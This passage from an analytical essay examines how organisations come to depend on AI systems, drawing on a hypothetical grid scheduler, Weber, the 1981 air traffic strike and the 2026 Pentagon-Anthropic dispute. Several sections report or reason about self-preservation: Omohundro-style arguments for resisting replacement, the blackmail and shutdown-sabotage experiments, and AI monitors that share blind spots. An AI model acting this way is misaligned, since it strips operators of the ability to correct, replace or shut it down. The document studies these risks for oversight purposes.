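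The authority's ability to switch the AI off would then depend mainly on how hard it would be to replace. Danielsson and Uthemann contrast this with today's flash crashes, sudden collapses in prices that exchanges can stop by halting trading. A halt would be much harder if the AI performed vital functions across many markets.

Their argument is a prediction and does not rest on data about authorities that have lost control. When they revised the paper in June 2024, they had only anecdotal evidence of how authorities used AI. It pointed mostly to routine forecasting, basic text analysis and low-level data processing, which suggested that authorities had barely taken the first step.

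### AI systems that check other AI systems

If people have too little time to check an AI system, an operator can use a second one to monitor it. Suppose 200 of the control room's 10,000 daily decisions are wrong. Controllers who examine 600 at random will see about 12 of them. Now suppose a monitor flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones. That makes 376 alarms a day, which the controllers have time to examine. If they recognise every error they see, they will catch 180 instead of 12.

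The benefit is this large only if the monitor raises few false alarms. If it flags 10% of the correct decisions, it raises 1,160 alarms, and the controllers have time to check only about half. They would then catch about 93 errors, still far better than working without a monitor.

Shared errors can also remove much of the benefit. Suppose the monitor shares the first system's blind spots in half of the 200 cases, perhaps because both use the same faulty forecast. If it flags none of these and 90% of the rest, 110 wrong decisions get through instead of 20. The controllers would also see fewer alarms, 286 instead of 376, and might conclude that things had improved.

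They could discover the problem by using their remaining time to examine decisions that the monitor did not flag. They should find about three errors a week if the monitor shares no blind spots with the first system, and about 25 if it shares half of that system's errors. But this works only if they can recognise an error without help from either system.

Adding a second checker can also make the first one less careful. Aghion and Tirole show that when several owners share a firm's profit, each has less reason to investigate, and the owners together may be less well informed than a single owner would be. A human reviewer who knows that an AI has already checked a change may likewise read it less closely.

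Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities consult AI systems from several vendors, but recognise that the systems may disagree. Someone then has to decide which is right. If no person can, the operator needs a rule, such as always taking the more cautious recommendation, and whoever writes the rule gains influence over every disputed case.

AI developers also report limits to how far a monitor can rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors "scalable oversight". Bodkin and colleagues report progress on methods for this in limited settings, but know of no documented case of a leading AI developer using them in production. AI code reviewers are common, but that does not show they would catch problems in a more capable system's work.

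An operator can test a monitor before relying on it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others to direct an AI system to sabotage research experiments and see whether the usual oversight catches the sabotage. The control room could run a similar test by giving the monitor deliberately bad schedules in a simulator. Even a monitor that catches them all might still miss a kind of error nobody thought to include.

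## Who exercises the influence: the system, its provider or nobody

An operator that can neither replace its AI system nor check its work will often go along with whatever the system proposes, but it may be unclear whose purposes this serves. If the controllers in the invented control room keep postponing repairs, the delays may serve the provider or a goal of the system's own. They may also serve nobody, if the company has slowly adjusted to what the system does well.

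### Goals that adjust to the system

The political theorist Langdon Winner called this kind of adjustment "reverse adaptation" in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). People change their goals to suit the tool they have, instead of choosing a tool to suit their goals as they normally would.

For example, the electricity company may have bought its scheduler to keep power cheap and to give the crews at the power stations a day's notice of their hours. The system cuts fuel costs better than any human scheduler, but nobody gave it data about the crews, so it constantly changes their hours. Fuel costs are easy to measure, so managers report them to the board, and the board starts to base bonuses on them. After five years, everyone takes a good schedule to mean a cheap one and treats a day's notice as something the crews complain about, although no manager ever decided to give it up.

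The change also makes the system harder to replace. Human schedulers who know the crews might do the original job better than the system, but they would do worse by the new standard. A company that compares the two on fuel costs alone will conclude that it has no alternative to the system.

A company that discovers it can prevent nearly all power cuts may sensibly make that a goal for the first time, and this change would not be reverse adaptation. One way to tell the difference is to show managers the old goal and what they have lost by abandoning it, then ask whether they would abandon it again.

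People also change their routines to suit a system. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that joined the chats and documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. It could file bug reports, schedule meetings and suggest that people take an argument elsewhere. To keep it from reading a message, people had to tag the message "#NoAgent", which added a step to any private remark to colleagues. The agent often misread the unwritten rules of a team's work, though, and in interviews with 17 users, the researchers found that users felt it should earn its autonomy step by step.

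A system can also gain authority from how people arrange their work around it. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a machine's output can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, even if the machine doesn't understand its role. If repair crews and electricity traders plan their week from a schedule the system produces, a controller who changes it has to phone them all, so she may leave a mediocre schedule alone even if she doesn't think its judgement is better than hers.

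A machine's influence also depends on what people believe about it, apart from what it does. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others in which people repeatedly played a game that tempted each player to cheat, although both did better if they cooperated. Some played against a person and others against a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage once players knew they were bots. In a control room, by contrast, a system with a reputation for never being wrong might have more influence than the quality of its schedules justifies.

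The warning that people could drift into dependence on machines is much older than AI. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional writer argues that machines have got people to do their struggling for them, because manufacturers who do not improve their machines lose to those who do. The writer also claims that people would die out within weeks if every machine vanished. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted a later version of the warning from a manifesto by Theodore Kaczynski, the bomber whose crimes Joy condemned. In it, people accept more and more of the machines' decisions because these work better than their own. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would be suicide.

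*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reviews expert views on advanced AI. Experts who fear that people will lose control of it describe many ways this could happen, from a sudden takeover by a single system to a gradual transfer of control as AI replaces people throughout the economy and politics. The gradual transfer could reach the point where people can no longer manage without AI even if no system has goals of its own.

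Drift is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to refute because almost any change in how people work with a machine could be called drift after the fact. The explanation is more useful when it predicts which goals a company will drop, such as goals the system has no data on.

### Why systems that are hard to remove accumulate

Hard-to-replace systems can come to dominate an organisation even if nobody changes a goal or a routine. Suppose a company runs 100 AI systems, half of them easy to replace and half hard. All cause trouble equally often, but the company tolerates more trouble from the hard-to-replace ones. Each year it removes 30% of the easy-to-replace systems and only 5% of the others. After five years, about 8 easy-to-replace and 39 hard-to-replace systems are left, so the hard-to-replace share has risen from 50% to over 80%. If the company instead fills every gap with a new system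 that is equally likely to be of either kind, it eventually has about six hard-to-replace systems for every easy-to-replace one.

No system in this example did anything to stay in use, and no manager preferred systems that were hard to replace. Someone who saw only the systems still in use might nevertheless conclude that AI systems entrench themselves.

The systems that companies keep might also be better, since companies build more around systems that work well. One could test this by comparing systems with similar records of trouble. If a company drops easily removed systems after a minor fault but keeps hard-to-remove ones after a serious fault, the difficulty of removal determines which systems stay.

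Selection can also shape what providers build. A provider may study which products its customers renew and copy the features those products share, without asking why they help. Some of those features may make the product hard to leave. Training an AI system on user feedback could have a similar effect if the feedback rewards answers that keep people coming back. The system might then behave as if it were trying to stay in use, although neither it nor its provider planned that.

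### A system with aims of its own

An AI system might also resist replacement because replacement would interfere with its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The argument assumes only that the system pursues some goal and can foresee what would happen to that goal if the system were replaced, not that the system is conscious or fears death.

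Suppose the scheduler's goal is to save as much fuel as possible over the next ten years. It saves 10 million a year, and the company is considering replacing it with a system that puts reliability first and would save only 4 million. Judged by the scheduler's goal, replacement would lose 60 million over the ten years. The scheduler would therefore have reason to give up to 60 million in fuel savings to prevent a replacement that was otherwise certain, or up to 6 million to make replacement ten percentage points less likely. A scheduler with a different goal, such as keeping every line below its limit, could have the same kind of reason to prevent its replacement.

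The argument depends on the scheduler's exact goal. If the new system would save 12 million a year, the old one should favor being replaced, because replacement would increase savings by 20 million. If the scheduler's goal is only to produce a good schedule for today, it has no reason to influence who produces tomorrow's. If it gives more weight to the company's instructions than to saving fuel, it should help with the handover.

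A system that did have such a reason could avoid replacement by making itself indispensable. It might store its notes in a form no other product could use, or advise the company to cancel its manual drills to save money. Crozier's maintenance men protected their position in a similar way. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this advice from an honest attempt to cut costs, which makes Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that AI optimises to become irreplaceable hard to support.

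*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists many definitions of the control problem, including one by the economist Joshua Gans. By his definition, people have a problem controlling an AI if its interests differ from theirs, it can use more resources than agents no stronger than people would hold, and it has more power than people do. Gans had superintelligent machines in mind. But if power comes from dependence, as Emerson held, a system of ordinary ability could have more power than its operator in one important relation. For example, a system that can only detect faults may be hard to refuse if nobody can detect them without it.

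### Experiments with a threat of replacement or shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether AI models resist replacement. They gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model had instructions to promote American competitiveness. It learnt from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with a model that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

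Some models also resorted to blackmail when the replacement shared their goal. The simple argument that models resist replacement to protect their goals does not explain this, because an equally good successor would pursue the same goal. The models may instead have been imitating stories in which a threatened machine fights back, or treating the planted secret as a hint about what to do next.

The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. They had deliberately closed off milder options and placed the secret where the model would see it, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This difference could mean that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, in which case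 ordinary tests would understate the danger. It could also arise because the runs in which the model doubted the scenario differed in other ways.

Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether AI models would allow a shutdown. It gave them a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

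Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown did, the models they tested complied every time. But in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade reported that some models still interfered with the shutdown even when the instructions explicitly forbade it, in one case in 97% of runs. The rates varied greatly with the wording and position of the instructions.

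These experiments are evidence that some models from 2025 would break rules to keep running so they could finish a task. But the models' power in these tests didn't come from being indispensable. In the email test, the model had a hold over the executive because it knew his secret, which any employee with access to the account could have used. In the shutdown test, the model had permission to edit a file. The operator could have shut down the model in either test without losing essential work.

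Bargaining would require an operator who needs the work and has no other way to get it. The system would have to withhold or shape the work to get something else, or act to keep the operator dependent, and the operator would have to give way for that reason. Neither experiment measured any of this. Researchers could do so by showing a model that only it can run a simulated plant, proposing something it has reason to oppose, and recording whether it mentions the plant's dependence on it.

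### The people who configure the system

*The Authority Resolution Framework* claims that leverage moves to whoever sets an AI system's objectives and permissions, and it bases this claim on a difference between human employees and AI agents. Employees persistently organise themselves in ways that open a gap between formal authority and what people actually obey, though they may not mean to. Shariff argues that an AI agent has no such tendency, and that it pursues whatever objective it has been given, with no interest in gathering authority for its own sake.

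Shariff argues that replacing employees with agents does not reduce office politics. An ambitious employee has purposes of his own, which get in his manager's way. Because an agent without ambition has no such purposes, it is a perfect instrument for whoever makes a few decisions about its design: its objective, the actions it may take, and the records it consults to find out whether it has the right to act. The power to make these decisions can be called configuration authority.

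In the control room, these decisions could be split among people who have never met. The provider may have chosen how heavily the scheduler penalises idle power stations, a local engineer may have decided which stations the scheduler can shut down, and a purchasing manager may have accepted the provider's standard settings with the contract. If the penalty for idle stations is high, the schedules will leave no slack for repairs. Whoever set the penalty could then have more influence over the control room than anyone who works there, even if they have never visited it. Shariff warns that companies often leave such settings to vendors' defaults and individual engineers, which the usual audits of who may approve what do not cover.

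Qadri and colleagues' study shows that developers, administrators and team members can share this authority. The developers decided what the agent could do and instructed it to be friendly, so that people would treat it as a teammate instead of a tool. An administrator in each team chose which folders and documents it could read by default. Individual members could extend or withdraw its access to their own files, and a team could remove the agent from the team's chat. The instruction to be friendly is the most interesting of these choices because it affected the agent's standing with colleagues who had no part in writing that instruction.

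*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* calls relationships between people and AI systems "layered", because the provider mediates and shapes what looks like an exchange between two parties. The same can happen with older software. Qadri and colleagues cite research by Clement on early company databases, which shifted control of organisational knowledge away from frontline staff. A clerk who used to know where everything was kept had to request it through a system that others had designed.

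Shariff's argument has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that agents lack ambition and offers no test of this. The blackmail and shutdown experiments cast doubt on the claim that agents have no ambition at all, although they may only show models pursuing a task too single-mindedly. Second, designers do not always get what they specify. A provider that cannot predict how its model will behave has formal authority over the configuration but lacks full real authority over the result. The more often a system surprises its developers, the less accurate it is to call it a perfect instrument.

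A provider can have authority over a system's configuration without using it against an operator. It may have set a high penalty for idle stations because most of its customers like low fuel bills. To show that the provider exercises power, one would need to find that it changes what the operator does in a way the operator would otherwise resist.

### How much the Pentagon relied on Claude

In 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) clashed with Anthropic over the company's AI model, Claude. The dispute is unusually good evidence because the department relied on Claude for important work, Anthropic openly refused a demand, and the department then tried to remove Claude.

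Claude was the first AI model that the Pentagon approved for its classified networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), and Anthropic had announced a 200-million-dollar defence contract in July 2025. Staff used Claude to search large sets of data and to write software. They also used it through the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. Analysts use Maven to examine satellite images and drone footage. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, relaying BBC reporting, describes how data from Maven then went to Claude and other language models, which helped to identify possible military targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

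Much of Maven's integration with Claude consisted of prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Joe Saunders, the head of a defence contractor, told Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. After the order to stop using Claude, some staff went back to using Excel to do by hand the work Claude had done. An official called the change wasteful.

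### What each side demanded

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition in which Anthropic gives its account of the negotiations. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

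The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies already forbade what Anthropic feared. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," defence undersecretary Emil Michael said in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The disagreement was therefore partly about who should make the final decision on how the military uses AI. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing a source, that the Pentagon's last offer would still have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers.

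On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms from hostile countries. He gave his department six months to phase out Anthropic's model, Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in the war.

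A Pentagon memo of 6 March set a 180-day deadline, 2 September, for removing Anthropic's technology, including from contractors' defence work. The memo allowed exemptions only for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Units that wanted an exemption therefore had to admit in writing how dependent they were on the technology. A lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

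### How the removal went

Some staff were reluctant and slow to switch, and others prepared to go back to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle. A contractor also told Military Times that IT staff hated the move because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. Meanwhile, the department arranged alternatives. At the end of August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its AI portal, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By mid-September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

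In October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC could not establish why the department had missed its deadline by more than a month (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline). People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. The removal took a little over seven months, much longer than a subscriber needs to change chatbots but well short of Saunders's 12 to 18 months.

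People disagree about how much the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's models disrupted its work. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that the change had not hampered operations. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play". Sankar had an interest in saying his company's platform coped well, and many of the staff who complained had liked Claude. Both accounts could be right if operations continued because people worked harder.

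The courts have not settled whether the department was entitled to act as it did. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Both rulings stand, so the department can keep excluding Claude from its systems and contracts (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.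 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Who had power over whom

Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept two limits on the use of Claude, even though the department was using Claude in a war. In Emerson's terms, the department depended heavily on Claude but had alternatives within months. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the ban that he shared Anthropic's red lines, but OpenAI soon signed its own deal. If all four companies had insisted on Anthropic's limits, the department would have had no alternative.

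Anthropic still had some power. The department kept using Claude for more than seven months, even though Anthropic had refused to lift the model's limits. That delay is a rough measure of how much power the department's dependence gave Anthropic. It would probably have been longer if the department had had to train people to replace Claude instead of moving to other AI models.

Anthropic stated its two limits openly and had a right to decide what it would sell, so the limits in themselves were also not informal power. Its informal power lay in how hard it was for the department to refuse those terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, made a related argument. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she argued that a company that enforces its limits openly does not pose the sort of danger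 for which the government may blacklist a supplier.

The majority was more concerned with the power to configure the system. It noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered necessary and authorised by the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its actions, not its motives, matter under the law. A customer in this position would have to worry about what the system might refuse after the next update, as well as what it refuses today.

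The majority found only that the fear was reasonable, not that Anthropic had secretly changed anything. In the California case, Judge Lin had concluded that the government had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a provider can hold configuration authority over a critical system, but not that Anthropic abused it.

Some evidence also points to influence that nobody planned. The staff who delayed the removal were defending habits and tools that suited them, and Anthropic did not need to ask them to. In the press accounts, people argued for keeping Claude, and Claude itself did not bargain with anyone.

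Palantir may have come out of the dispute in the strongest position. The department changed the model but kept the platform. If Sankar is right that Maven works as well without Claude, Palantir has made the models interchangeable, which weakens their providers. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon could replace Maven in seven months. A company that connects an operator to several competing models might be much harder to remove than any one of those models.

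### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Who benefits is an unreliable guide to who has influence. A provider gains when customers cannot leave, even if they became dependent gradually, without anyone intending it. An AI system whose goal is to save fuel counts as benefiting from every fuel-saving schedule that a company chooses for its own reasons. A better test is to change one thing at a time and observe how the operator's behaviour responds.

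The company could test whether the controllers are deferring to the system's reputation by adapting the experiment with bots. It would show controllers the same schedules, labelled at random as the work of the AI system or of an experienced colleague. If they accept a schedule more often when they think the system produced it, their belief about its source is influencing them. This would not be evidence that the system or its provider is trying to influence them.

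A system with aims can be expected to respond to the threat of replacement. In a simulator, the company could ask the system 400 times whether to hold a manual drill, and in half of the runs mention that a successful drill would lead the company to replace it. Suppose the system advises against the drill in 10 of the 200 ordinary runs and in 30 of the 200 runs with the threat. Chance would produce a difference that large only about once in a thousand trials. The company should repeat the test with a successor that shares the system's goal. If the advice still changes, protecting that goal cannot explain it, since the successor would pursue the same goal, and imitation or a misleading prompt becomes a more likely explanation. A system that recognised the simulator might hide the effect.

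If the influence comes from the provider, it should change when the provider changes the system. The company could record every update and settings change, and check whether its own behaviour shifts afterwards. It would be suspicious if the system began recommending more of the provider's other products just before the contract came up for renewal. With an open model, the company could also run a fixed copy on its own machines. The provider could then no longer change that copy, although any preferences it had built in during training would remain.

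Drift should continue even when nobody is directing it. If the company froze the software and its settings for a year and managers still gave less and less weight to the crews' notice, updates could not be the cause. The company could then give one group of controllers a report that lists each crew's notice next to the fuel cost. If those controllers started changing schedules for the crews' sake, they had cared about the crews all along but had stopped seeing how the schedules affected them.

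## How dependence on AI differs from dependence on people

The Pentagon took a little over seven months to replace one AI model with others. By Max Weber's account, a ruler would find it far harder to do without his officials. In his chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, Weber called an established bureaucracy one of the hardest social structures to destroy.

### Why officials are hard to remove

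Officials have expert training, and each does one specialised part of the work and is used to fitting it together with the others. If they stop, chaos follows, and outsiders cannot easily restore order by improvising. Weber thought it naive of some anarchists to hope that destroying the state's documents would break its hold, because officials and citizens would still have the habit of following the old rules.

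Whoever is nominally in charge of officials, whether a king, a parliament or the voters, is a "dilettante facing the expert". Frederick the Great of Prussia issued furious decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them. Officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret and by resisting a parliament's attempts to find things out for itself, since a poorly informed parliament has little power over them.

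Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to make anyone powerful, since slaves would then have been powerful wherever they did most of the work. Emerson's rule equates one party's power with the other's dependence, but it can still explain this case because it applies in both directions. An owner needed slaves in general but could punish or sell any one of them, and each slave depended on that owner for food and shelter.

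Rulers also had defences against their officials. Weber describes how they used committees of experts to keep one another in check, and how a steady supply of ambitious juniors could replace an awkward official. A constitutional king often had more influence over the administration than an absolute monarch, who had to rely on his officials for information, because the king could also learn from public criticism.

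Weber described an ideal type, a deliberately pure version of something usually mixed in practice. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia article, notes that critics have also questioned the model's accuracy. This section therefore considers a case in which experts whom a government badly needed did stop work.

### The 1981 air traffic controllers' strike

In June 1981, the US air traffic controllers' union, PATCO, reached a tentative agreement with the controllers' employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The members rejected it and went on strike on 3 August. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports an FAA estimate that about 12,300 of the union's 15,000 members walked out. On 5 August Reagan fired the 11,345 who had stayed out, and in October the union lost its legal recognition, according to ABA Journal's *August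 5, 1981*. Only 440 controllers won their jobs back on appeal.

The controllers had seemed to be in a very strong position, because they dealt with a problem that changed by the minute and airlines could not fly safely without someone to do their job. *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that about 11,400 of a workforce of 17,272 walked out.

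According to the encyclopedia entry *1981 Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization strike*, government officials had drawn up a contingency plan before the strike and put it into effect at once. UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* lists the people who took over: about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers. The government also reduced their workload by cutting about 7,000 flights, which left roughly half the usual number, and it managed traffic with methods that Airways says the union had previously supported.

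The NTSB investigated in August and September, surveying 45 facilities and interviewing about 220 controllers and supervisors. It found that the system could handle 75% to 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. The system was then running with about a third as many people.

Rebuilding the workforce took much longer. The FAA began taking applications on 17 August, but GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, reports that the number of fully qualified controllers had fallen from 13,200 to about 3,400. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that there were still only 10,800 in September 1990, nine years after the strike, and that 45% of trainees were failing. Thousands of experienced controllers whom Reagan had fired were available in principle. But in a survey for GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986), 60% of working controllers and 85% of facility managers opposed rehiring any of them, partly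 because they feared it would hurt morale.

The NTSB concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure to keep planes flying. Five years later, a consultant to GAO concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike, and GAO advised the FAA to restrict traffic until it had enough qualified staff. Both findings may be right, because the NTSB saw a small staff handling reduced traffic, whereas GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) describes fewer controllers handling considerably more traffic than before the strike. The fallback was adequate for reduced traffic but became risky when traffic grew back before the FAA had rebuilt its staff.

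Experts can thus lose a dispute even when they are very hard to replace. The FAA could not fully replace the strikers in nine years, but it won because within days it had enough people to run a reduced service. Its supervisors made this possible because, unlike those in Crozier's tobacco plants, they could do the strikers' work. A private company might not have held out as easily. Much of the harm from the strike fell on the airlines and their passengers, and according to an account that UTA Libraries cites, the public blamed the union.

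### Interests, pay and organisation

The controllers struck because they wanted something from their employer. An AI scheduler has no pension or working hours to bargain over, so an operator that uses one is less exposed to strikes. However, the provider can still raise its prices or withdraw the service, and the operator may end up in a dispute with a provider that is harder to replace than its staff were.

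Employees' interests also give an employer power over them. If the FAA's estimate is right, about 950 strikers went back to work in time to avoid dismissal. Nobody can influence a scheduling program by threatening its livelihood, but an operator can change its instructions or remove it without its consent. This control is stronger than any an employer has over its staff, but it requires access to the settings and the model. An operator without that access is more dependent than an ordinary employer, because it can neither reward nor alter the system and has to press the provider through the contract.

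AI systems might one day have something to bargain for. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could hold assets under a human owner. It suggests that an owner might rationally pay the agents a salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. The salary would give the owner a new way to influence the agents, but it would also give them something to lose in a dispute, and so a reason to bargain. Both effects would depend on the agents having goals stable enough for payment to matter.

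Getting every worker to join a strike is difficult. PATCO thought its strike could succeed if every member took part, but nearly one in five kept working. Copies of one AI model could stop together without a union, because a request that makes one copy refuse will probably make the others refuse too. An operator that relies on many copies could therefore face a more complete stoppage than any union has managed, even if the copies never communicated. But whoever can correct the model can also end the stoppage in every copy at once.

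### Copies and their faults

Copying makes any single AI system much easier to replace than a trained person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people need years of training and their expertise can't be copied directly, while another copy of an AI system requires only computing power. If the FAA could have made three copies of each of its 3,400 remaining qualified controllers, it would have had more controllers than it started with. An operator that holds its own copy of a model benefits most from copying. If only the provider may make copies, the operator no longer depends on one machine but still depends on the provider.

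Copying AI systems also affects the supply of skilled people. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in a skill once they believe that AI will soon take it over. A student who expects AI to schedule power stations has little reason to learn how. The electricity company could then run out of people who could replace the AI, whether or not the AI turned out to be any good.

Copies of the same AI model have the same faults, which makes it harder for the organizations that use them to borrow help from each other. Suppose ten electricity companies share one emergency crew, and each company's scheduler fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, a company whose scheduler has failed has about a 9% chance (1 − 0.99⁹) that at least one other company needs the crew on the same day. If every failure comes from a faulty update to a model they all use, all ten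 need the crew at once. Military controllers were useful during the 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike partly because they were not in the union and so were not part of the dispute.

AI systems can also fail with less notice. Six weeks passed between the tentative agreement and the controllers' strike, and the government used that time to prepare. A faulty update can stop a grid's scheduler in a second. The company may restore it just as quickly, but until it does, the grid cannot rely on a fallback that takes two days to assemble. The speed of failure therefore increases dependence most where the work cannot be delayed.

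### Testing, know-how and hardware

An operator can learn things about an AI system that no employer could learn about an employee. It can run the scheduler through the same simulated storm a thousand times with small changes, and record every instruction the scheduler sends. This reduces the operator's dependence, provided that the operator controls the records and the system behaves in tests as it does at work. If the provider keeps the records, the operator may know less about the system than a minister knows about his civil servants. Weber thought that secrets were safer in a company's books than in public files. He also thought that business experts understood their field better than officials did, because a company that miscalculates can go bankrupt.

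An expert can train a successor, though this takes time and the expert may not want to. An AI system's know-how transfers perfectly to another copy of the same model, but it is harder to transfer to people or to a different model, since the system may be unable to explain what it has learnt in a form they can use. Operators therefore become less dependent on a particular machine but may become more dependent on a particular model.

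Operators can also try doing without an AI system with little disruption. The electricity company can switch its scheduler off for an hour on a mild Sunday and then switch it back on, without the resentment that firing and rehiring people can cause. The FAA could not fire 11,345 strikers temporarily as a test, and many of the people who stayed did not want them back.

AI systems also depend on people to make the chips, supply the electricity, cool the data centres and replace broken parts. In Emerson's terms, this dependence gives people as a group a great deal of power over AI systems, for as long as machines cannot do these jobs themselves. It gives a single operator less power, because the people who keep its AI running usually work for other companies. It can even make the operator more vulnerable. The control room's scheduler runs on electricity from the grid it schedules, so after a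 long blackout the company might have to restart the grid without the scheduler.

Most of these differences can make AI systems either easier or harder to depend on than people, depending on whether the operator has access to the model and its records. An operator with access can reduce its dependence by copying the system, testing it and changing its instructions, but these abilities mostly benefit the provider if the operator lacks access. Shared faults and speed are a problem for the operator in either case.

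### Cooperation as a check

Dependence on people can frustrate rulers and employers, but it can also restrain them. Suppose a minister's illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the order needs only five officials, that chance is 77%. If it needs 100 copies of one AI model that all decide alike, the chance is 95%, the same as for a single official.

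The calculation overstates the check that refusal provides, because one refusal stops an order only if nobody else will carry it out. In 1981, about 70% of the FAA's air traffic controllers refused to work, but most scheduled flights continued. Still, even an official who is easy to replace can delay an order or tell a journalist about it.

Weber's examples also give reason to doubt that officials are much of a check. He observed that a bureaucracy keeps running smoothly after an enemy occupies the country, and the enemy needs to replace only the top officials. When officials do resist, the results may be bad, as when Frederick the Great's officials blocked the abolition of serfdom.

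People inside an organisation also make up for its mistakes without openly refusing anything. Shariff argues that human judgement has quietly compensated for the gap between companies' written rules about who decides and their actual practice, and that AI agents remove this judgement. An experienced scheduler told to minimise fuel costs would probably not leave a hospital's line without backup, even if nobody had mentioned hospitals. An AI agent might show the same good sense if its developers had trained it to. The company would then depend on the developers having anticipated such cases, rather than on a dozen people with different experiences.

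### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run the administration. The second reason may be more important, and Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook it because every society so far has depended on people in these ways.

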